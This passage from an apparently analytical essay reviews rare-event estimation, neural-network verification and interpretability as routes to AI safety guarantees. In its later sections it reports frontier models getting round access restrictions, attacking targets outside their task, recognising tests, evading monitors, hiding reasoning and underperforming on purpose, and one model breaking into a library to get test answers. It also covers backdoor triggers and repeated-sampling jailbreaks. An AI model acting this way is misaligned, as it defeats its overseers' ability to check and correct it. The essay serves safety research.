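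Testers cannot sample some triggers. ARC's example is a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has been able to factorise. A developer who could only run the model would not see the behaviour until somebody found the factors. Testers can still describe the input, however, and ARC wants estimators that work from such a description.

Hilton's audience doubted that the plan covers enough. One person asked how anyone would find a distribution that contained the triggers, since real triggers may be ones nobody would predict. Hilton answered that the distribution could be randomised enough that something in it works. This helps when testers don't know the details of a situation, but less when they haven't thought of that kind of situation at all. Another person said that realistic threats involve long interactions, not just a single input. Hilton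 agreed that a useful method would have to handle a model that writes at length and runs its own code, and called this "kind of scarily ambitious".

### The first experiments, and what followed

Wu and Hilton tried the problem on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model predicting a particular token on random text from one of eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled Spanish tokens. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once in plain sampling.

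Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence of the event on that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. One method changed the odds of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, using a step adapted from a known jailbreaking algorithm.

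The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the activity of the model's final layer on n random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated pieces. On the assumption that the pieces were independent, it then combined every first piece with every second one, turning n records into n² artificial ones. In principle, 65,536 runs of the model give about 4 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids going through them individually.

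Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve barely beat guessing the same number for every token. A year later, Hilton still said that methods that don't exploit a model's internal structure were ahead. By then, ARC had gone back to simpler networks, where it developed the matching sampling principle.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in the losing approach, which bases its estimates on internal activity, for two reasons. First, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model computes SHA-256, a standard hash function, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output's probability at once. Second, developers lower an importance-sampling estimate by training the model on the bad inputs they have found,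 which is essentially ordinary adversarial training. Lowering an estimate based on internal activity could remove behaviour that nobody had managed to trigger. The estimates that Wu and colleagues made for random networks can already guide training, but only in simple settings.

A single token is an unrealistic example of a catastrophe, since developers could block it. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal property can describe much more complex behaviour. For example, they would count a model as writing buggy code if a second language model, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This makes the property precise enough to estimate, but only as good as the second model's judgement.

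Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models and found the ranking less clear-cut. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which would not be available in a real application. Without the formula, the importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. This is a serious error for safety because it makes events that do happen look impossible.

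Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one in ten random activity patterns reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, nine levels give a probability of 10⁻⁹. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate.

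They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, even if it is less accurate overall. But this tendency doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and they state that their estimates don't certify anything. Some of the activity patterns their method finds may not correspond to any real text.

#### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Chatbots introduce a different source of chance because they usually choose each token partly at random. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, always picked the likeliest next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least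 one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating a simple prompt. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

To estimate such rates more efficiently, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, sample from that version, and reweight the results. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With the same reduction, a harm at one in a billion would still require 150 to 300 million samples, down from 3 billion.

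They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so the estimated risk of one wording is a poor predictor of another's. They had some success in predicting the average and worst risk of new requests from the risks of tested ones. These predictions are less trustworthy when the new requests differ from the tested ones, and attackers will try to find requests that do.

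*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes a similar approach but alters the model's weights. It identifies a general weakness of importance sampling. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original does, the estimate can become highly unstable or collapse. The altered model therefore has to produce the harmful answers the original would give, not just many harmful answers.

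### Is a small risk what safety means?

People who want worst-case guarantees argue that good average behaviour doesn't protect against an opponent who is looking for the inputs that cause failures. Hilton says the interest in tiny probabilities is really an interest in worst-case behaviour, because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. Jailbreakers already search for such inputs. A deceptive model would be worse, because it would do the searching itself and wait for a situation in which misbehaving served its goals. Its average behaviour in tests would show only how it acts when it thinks it may be being tested.

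The reply is that the other technologies we rely on don't meet a worst-case standard either. No bridge, aircraft or medicine comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, and even the progress in bridge-building that Dalrymple and colleagues hold up as a model only made collapses rarer. On this view, "safe" means that the estimated risk is sufficiently small. Winer likewise describes ARC's plan as training a model until the estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is "acceptably small". Even some of the verifiers that advocates of guaranteed safe AI want would establish only an upper limit on the probability of failure.

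A demand for zero risk would indeed rule out almost everything. But the comparison with bridges understates the risk from AI. Attackers can search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas wind doesn't target a bridge's weakest bolt. One collapse rarely brings down other bridges, but every copy of a model has the same weights and is likely to fail on the same input. Engineers also know the failure rate of bridges from a long record of collapses. Learning the rate of AI catastrophes that way would require catastrophes to happen. The estimate would have to come from theory instead, and ARC's theory doesn't yet work for trained language models.

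Much of the disagreement goes away once the harm is specified. If a model misreads an invoice or gets a date wrong, the damage is limited, people can usually fix it, and hardly anyone gains by searching for inputs that cause the error. The average rate is the right measure for such errors, and ordinary testing can estimate it with little effort, as long as developers keep checking whether the inputs have changed.

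It is harder to say whether deliberate misuse calls for a worst-case or an average-case guarantee. The average over ordinary users is nearly irrelevant, because the risk comes from people trying to get harmful answers. If each success does limited damage, as with a fraudulent email, a failure rate is still informative as long as it covers attackers' requests and their repeated attempts. If a single success could help someone kill thousands of people, the argument for a worst-case guarantee is stronger.

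It also has the better argument about irreversible harms that the model itself conceals. A hidden trigger would probably be in a part of the network that nobody had explained. A compact proof would count that part against the model, while a mechanistic estimate would treat it as harmless until someone pointed out the trigger. An average-case theorem loses most of this advantage. A trigger that responds to one input in a billion lowers the average score by a billionth, so a bound of 95%, or even 99.9999%, can be true of a model that has one.

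## How large a model these standards have reached

A guarantee about rare or hidden behaviour matters most for models large enough to cause serious harm. Published results cover networks with ten to more than 100 million weights, but this range is misleading because researchers try to account for everything the smallest networks do, while for the largest they prove one fact about one small part or a few inputs.

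### Ten, 32 and 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and must output the position of the second largest. It wants a mechanistic estimate of how often each network is right when the numbers are drawn from a bell curve.

At each step, the network updates its neurons by the rule

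new state = ReLU(W × old state + u × new number),

where W is a table of weights and u is a list of them. After the last number, another table converts the state into one score per position.

The simplest network that ARC walks through has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and must pick the position of the second largest, which here is the smaller one. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After it reads x₀ and x₁, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first position then scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

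The trained network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain why it does so well, ARC looks at the second position's lead over the first. The possible pairs (x₀, x₁) form a plane, which the network's ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the lead has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.

The network is right if this lead is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, so there we only need to know which of a₀ and a₁ is bigger. The line runs through the other two wedges, where the network is perfect only if a₀ equals a₁. In fact a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹ (2,048). The line where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the true one, and about one pair in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 falls between the two lines.

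ARC needed only a handful of operations to get this figure, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of test inputs to be as precise. Under surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits, the explanation totals 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers a model fully understood when this total matches the amount of optimisation in training, which 40 bits plausibly does.

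ARC acknowledges that this analysis is close to brute force, because it checks the wedges one by one. In a deeper network, the number of such regions grows exponentially. An explanation that listed them all would soon require more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to treat many regions together, and its estimates were roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was with the first.

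#### Where the analysis stops

The third network, with 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. Neurons 2 and 4, for example, together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. The table shows the values they would hold for the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9.

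| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Two of the three calculate the maximum with one recent number left out, which is useful because the maximum drops only if that number was the largest. ARC extended the idea by hand to a network with 22 neurons that calculates all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

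The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be using exactly that method. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC hasn't explained have dense connections to the others, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the hand-built network. ARC also hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximate descriptions of the other five. Its partial understanding therefore doesn't give a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

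ARC has posed a public challenge to design a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-weight network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered copies. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

Nobody appears to have announced a solution, and in 2026 Christiano still described explaining these models as a future milestone. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on networks with far more weights, but those weights were random rather than trained. They point out that the underlying conjecture would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. ARC can't yet do the equivalent for a network trained to find the second-largest of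 ten numbers.

#### Why 8,320 weights can be easier than 432

The four-number transformer has 19 times as many weights as ARC's unsolved network, yet Gross and colleagues proved that it is right at least 95% of the time. Depth explains part of the difference. The transformer has one attention step, and the rest of its calculation reduces to table lookups. The recurrent network applies ReLU to 16 neurons ten times in a row, so its answer depends on 160 on-or-off states, most of which depend on earlier ones.

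ARC's standard is also harder to meet in one respect. The proven lower bound on the transformer's accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points below the true value of 99.92%. The bound is certain, but testing one random input and guessing 100% if the model gets it right, or 0% if it gets it wrong, would give an estimate with a smaller squared error on average.

### A circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

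Neel Somani, an independent researcher, makes a much narrower claim about a much larger network. In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani verifies four properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, over 1,280 fixed prompts. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Its three connections lead from the input tokens to the first MLP, then to one attention head, and then to the output scores.

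- On every prompt, the circuit gives the correct mark a higher score than the other one.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the prompt doesn't change the choice.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the last internal vector shifts by up to 0.01.

All the checks together took 67 seconds.

#### What Somani changed first

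The verified model was heavily modified. Somani started from a version trained with a simpler activation function and with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that gives many positions exactly zero attention. Further training removed all 25 normalisation layers, which use square roots and divisions that are awkward for a solver.

Attention was a bigger obstacle because an ordinary head scores each position by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. Across 768 dimensions, these products make the formulas intractable. Somani replaced the scoring in two heads with short programs that use the tokens' identities and positions to determine where each head attends.

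After Somani retrained the whole model to work with these programs, it gave the right answers, but removing the programs didn't change those answers. Somani then trained only the parts that carry information through the program heads and froze every other weight, which prevents training from creating a new route around the programs.

However, the model already had such a route. Before inserting any programs, Somani deleted both original heads, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The final circuit describes one way the modified model can choose the right mark, and the rest of the network contains at least one other.

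#### Checking prompts one at a time

The verifier handles each prompt separately. Fixing the prompt also fixes the position that the program selects, and exact arithmetic settles whether each activation is positive or negative, which leaves a calculation with known numbers. The verifier therefore checks the first property by going through 1,280 cases. After 16 seconds of preparation, each prompt takes about 0.04 seconds, and twice as many prompts would take about twice as long. In a compact proof, by contrast, the explanation would let one calculation cover many prompts.

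Somani accepts that enumeration is enough to compare the choices on a fixed list and argues that the other properties add something. The fourth does cover infinitely many cases, but only for changes made at the last step, where the scores depend linearly on the internal vector. The choice is safe there whenever

lead of the correct mark > 0.01 × (sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights).

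This argument is short and valid, but it avoids every nonlinear part of the network. All four properties apply only to prompts on the list, and Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample for an artificial input outside it.

#### The same task with brackets

Somani also looked for a circuit that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. As with quotation marks, the model has to find the opening symbol and copy its type. Somani verified circuits for both tasks in a tiny transformer with about 8,000 weights. The circuit for quotation marks has three connections, and the one for brackets has six.

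In the larger model, Somani first tried to find circuits in the trained network without installing any programs. In each attempt, Somani selected a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it on new prompts.

| Prompts used to select the circuits | New prompts | Quotation marks correct | Brackets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

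The perfect bracket result in the last row came from a circuit with 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The quotation circuit in the same row had only 17 connections but failed on one prompt. Somani then gave up looking for an exact small circuit and built one instead.

Because the two tasks are so similar, their difficulty can't explain the gap. One behaviour seems to be spread much more widely through the model than the other, and nobody could have predicted this from the task. A small verified circuit for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a similar behaviour also has a small circuit.

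### Vision circuits over small regions

Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan cover continuous ranges of inputs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They give the same image to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside a candidate circuit is set to zero. A verifier then checks whether the two scores for the correct class can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a region around the image. Their algorithm starts with the whole network, tries deleting one part at a time, and keeps each deletion that the verifier can certify.

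Their networks are small. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 weights, and the other three have at most a few hundred thousand, judging by their layer sizes. The table shows the main results, with circuit sizes in neurons for the digit network and in image filters for the others. Each circuit covers the regions around three images of the same kind, and the times are for finding one circuit.

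| Images | Largest change per pixel | Average circuit size | Average time | Circuits from ordinary sampling that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 15.8 neurons | 612 s | 19.2% |
| Runways | 0.005 | 6.8 of 8 filters | 180 s | 9.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 29.6 of 48 filters | 991 s | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects | 0.015 | 19.2 of 72 filters | 2,971 s | 46.5% |

The last column is a good argument for the method. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs were only slightly smaller and took under a third of a second to find, but most of them failed to match the network at some point in the region.

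The regions are tiny, though. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.015 is about four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which people can barely see. Larger regions need larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 to the digits, the certified circuit grew to about 29 neurons, most of the network, and took almost half an hour to find.

A circuit could pass if its score differed from the network's by up to 2 for digits and everyday objects, or up to 5 for traffic signs. The main test compared only the correct class's score, so a circuit could pass and still pick a different class.

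### What the verifiers can handle

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for neural networks. It calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's value over the whole region, passing them forward through the layers. If the limits on the output are tight enough, they prove the property. If not, the tool splits the problem, for example into one case where a ReLU is on and another where it is off, and tries again. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases. In a larger region, more ReLUs could be either on or off, so the amount of computation can grow quickly.

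Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and α,β-CROWN won. Each tool ran on a rented machine with at most one graphics processor. The table shows some of the networks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
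|---|---|---|
| Controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organisers set these problems, and there may be no tool that can solve every problem about a given network. A problem's difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on the number of weights. The largest image generator has 68 million weights, but only five of its inputs vary. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all of them.

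Transformers are much harder to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* how the designers of the vision-transformer problems kept the networks manageable. They used only two or three layers with three attention heads each, replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind of normalisation, and trained the networks to resist small changes. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Verification tools have 100 seconds per image to prove that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 can't alter the network's answer. GPT-2 Small has about 1,500 times as many weights as the larger of these networks, and is itself tiny by current standards.

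The smallest network in the table, with 275 weights, has the property closest to what advocates of guaranteed safe AI want. It is part of a problem about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, with a Lyapunov function as the certificate. The simulation uses another small network trained to imitate the drone's dynamics, so even this guarantee depends on how accurate the imitation is.

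One 2026 result supports the hope that AI will speed this work up. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, largely built the second-place tool, vibecheck, under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University over about two months. This is strong evidence that AI can write good verification software. But the networks that Ladner and colleagues list range from 100 to 138 million weights, the same range as in the previous year's report. Another entrant, NNV, includes a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

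### What follows for frontier models

The claims narrow as the models get larger. They cover the whole behaviour of ARC's 32-weight network, a small region around a few images for the vision networks, and a choice between two tokens on 1,280 prompts for Somani's GPT-2-sized model. Extrapolating from this growth in model size to frontier models would therefore be a mistake.

Proving narrow claims about much larger models seems feasible. Somani's verifier doesn't have to encode the frozen part of the network, so most of its work depends on the circuit and the number of prompts. Somani suggests that the method may also apply to ordinary pretrained models, though nobody has tested this. Verifying a three-connection circuit in a model a thousand times larger would be useful engineering, but it would provide very little evidence about whether anyone could explain the rest of that model.

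The rest of the model matters because most safety claims are about what a system will not do. One circuit is enough to show that a model can close a quotation correctly, but showing that it will never help with a bioweapon requires ruling out every route by which it could. Even if researchers verified a circuit that makes a model refuse such requests, another part of the network might still produce the dangerous answer, just as Somani's model had a second route to the right quotation mark. A proof about a circuit could support a safety claim only alongside an argument, covering the whole network, that nothing outside the circuit can override it.

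The size of the models whose whole behaviour has been explained shows no upward trend to extrapolate. ARC's failure with a 432-weight model shows that nobody has a method ready to scale. It doesn't show that the task is impossible, and ARC thinks that interpretability researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models. ARC adds that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so understanding these small networks is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding large ones.

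ARC's argument seems right to me as a practical test, even if it isn't a strict requirement. A plausible objection is that very small networks are unusually hard to read. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, while ARC's clean solution to the same task uses 22, so training may have combined several functions in the same neurons. A larger network has room to keep them separate. But Somani's bracket task is evidence against this objection, because the larger model used all its heads for something that a tiny model did with six connections.

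Solving the challenge would be evidence of progress, especially if the solution came from an automatic method that also worked on the larger networks in the collection.

### Models built to be verifiable

Developers could make the problem easier by training models with verification in mind. Somani's measurements suggest that some of the changes would reduce performance only slightly. Switching to sparsemax and the simpler activation function, then removing normalisation, raised the model's perplexity on web text by about 7%, with nearly all of the increase coming from the first two changes. Installing the programs brought the total increase to about 11%. By comparison, the constraints that Newhouse and colleagues used to stop errors from growing between layers cut a language model's accuracy by nearly half.

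The easy changes make each step of the calculation easier for a solver to represent. In the tiny transformer, removing normalisation cut the number of logical statements needed per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000, and installing programs cut it to 31,000. But these changes don't simplify the model's behaviour. Somani still had to choose a task, find programs for it and recalibrate the heads, and would have to repeat this for every new behaviour.

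Sparse training addresses that problem more directly. Leo Gao and colleagues have trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to few others, and Somani calls the resulting circuits unusually legible. ARC's work also suggests that sparsity helps, since the five neurons it could describe in the 432-weight network were the ones with few strong connections.

Legible circuits can still mislead people. Somani took two circuits from the work on sparse transformers, trained a small network to imitate each, and proposed a short program as an explanation. Both programs matched all the examples used to fit them. A solver certified the bracket program over a bounded set of simplified inputs, but it refuted the quotation program with a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

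Sparse or simplified models therefore make it more likely that particular explanations can be checked, even in models much larger than those in ARC's collection. They would do more for safety if someone could use their structure to bound a whole model's behaviour, but nobody seems to have done that for a sparse language model of any size. Even then, such bounds would help with frontier systems only if developers accepted the drawbacks of sparse or simplified models and built their systems that way from the start.

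## Whether this work deserves priority now

The people who study networks with a few hundred weights could instead use cruder tools on frontier models. Hatfield-Dodds makes this argument about formal verification, and the strongest version now comes from interpretability researchers who once wanted full explanations.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why they gave up that goal. They now pick a problem whose solution would help AGI go well, find a task on current models that tracks progress on it (a proxy task), and try the simplest methods first. They judge each method by how well it does on the proxy task.

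Their main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken a huge amount of research effort, did no better than this simple method.

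The audit is good evidence for the pragmatic view. The team repaired a broken safety test with a very incomplete understanding of a frontier model, and nobody has done anything comparable with a proof. It's less clear what the 8% measures. If the subtracted direction also represented something related to misbehaviour, removing it could have caused some of the misbehaviour the team saw. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers have to check for it.

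Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving them and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, without knowing how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on actual tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but the classifiers mostly didn't. They conclude that even attempts at complete reverse engineering should have to show results on tasks.

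Part of this criticism doesn't apply to proofs, because an accuracy bound of 95% has a definite meaning and a clear use. But known methods would give only vacuous bounds for a frontier model, and these are useless for any task. Nanda and colleagues also hold work on toy models, and even on GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard than work on current models, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Nearly all the research on compact proofs and mechanistic estimates uses small models of this kind.

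They want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they particularly value results within two to five, since they think AGI could plausibly arrive that soon. They call complete reverse engineering one bet among several and aren't asking anyone to abandon it, but they claim that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good working on current models.

### The ambitious reply

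Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of his personal views. He gives two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully.

The first reason is that researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which hypothesis is right, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by adding print statements, each of which reveals a little and may mislead. A debugger lets the programmer look at everything at once and discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. The second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

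Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. He says that the strongest measures so far give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers start with weaker measures and try to work up to stronger ones. He sees the zero scores as room for improvement. But researchers can't use identical scores to rank explanations, and vacuous bounds create the same problem.

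Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the team trained its models from scratch to be sparse, and Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. He thinks the field could progress from here to an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model with more than 100 million weights.

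ARC would prefer a much smaller step. It thinks ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with "partially understanding incredibly complex models", and it suspects this is partly because of confusion over what counts as an explanation. ARC's own attempt stopped at 432 weights, so GPT-1 seems a very distant goal.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because AI systems take in much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in their head. Even to be certain of the answer to a single question about the network, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it invalidates that answer. They could settle for good heuristic arguments instead, but the commenter then sees little reason to call the work ambitious. This objection is strong against Gao's goal but weaker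 against ARC, which doesn't need anyone to understand its explanations, though it still has to show that it can find them.

### What OpenAI relied on to release Astra

Developers could present a proof as part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper traces safety cases to safety-critical industries.

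OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show what evidence one leading developer uses in practice. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Behaviour tested | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 0% | 55.4% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access restriction | 19% | 64% |
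| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 0% | 52% |
| Gets a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% |

OpenAI designed the first and third tests to provoke bad behaviour. For the last one, it took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next step. Another AI model then judged the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, using simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, but treats this as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly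 on the model being well aligned.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the reasons for releasing Astra in seven points and doesn't mention a proof or a mechanistic estimate. The alignment results in the system card come from observing what the model does and reading what it writes. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 shows that a developer will use evidence from inside a model when it solves a practical problem, but that evidence came from a steering experiment, which does not provide a guarantee.

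A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added a statement that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In the coding simulation, the judge flagged none of Astra's responses at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such event in 54,218 tasks, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 18,000 for tasks like these. This bound assumes that the judge missed nothing and that Astra would have behaved the same way in real use.

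The last assumption is doubtful. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Apollo had only three days of testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

### When written reasoning reveals less

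Much of this evidence depends on models writing out their reasoning before they act, because a monitor can then read what a model is planning. OpenAI reports that this kind of monitoring works much less well for Astra than for earlier models, because Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information and Astra has more control over what it writes. In one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped detection. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

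In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx called the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". She was referring to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's AI library to get the answers to a test. OpenAI told Axios that it hadn't intended its model Astra to write out its reasoning less often. OpenAI also points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

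The change matters more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that a monitor can catch many highly destructive actions without access to the model's reasoning. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch, because a poor result looks the same whether or not the model could have done better. If the reasoning doesn't reveal this either, the remaining evidence is inside the network.

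This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but simple methods benefit first. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives such as monitoring activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise something in those numbers. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe can run on a frontier model today without anyone first having to explain how the network works.

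Probes have weaknesses that a full explanation wouldn't share. Training them requires examples of the behaviour, which are difficult to supply for a kind of deception that nobody has seen. A successful probe may also show less than it seems to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a network can contain information that it doesn't use to produce its behaviour. It also says that the field still lacks a general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from interpretability results.

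Another commenter on Gao's post adds that if developers use such a signal to decide which models to keep, they will tend to select models that hide from it. The commenter expects methods based on deeper understanding to resist this better, because they would let developers correct the cause of a problem. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until such methods work on a model capable of hiding something. Astra's results make it more likely that current monitoring will fail, but they don't indicate whether proofs or mechanistic estimates will be ready to replace it.

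### The argument for priority

The case for putting proofs and mechanistic estimates first has three premises:

1. Behavioural evidence can't exclude rare or concealed failures.
2. Researchers can reach a stricter standard before AI systems become powerful enough for such failures to be catastrophic.
3. Work done now brings that standard closer.

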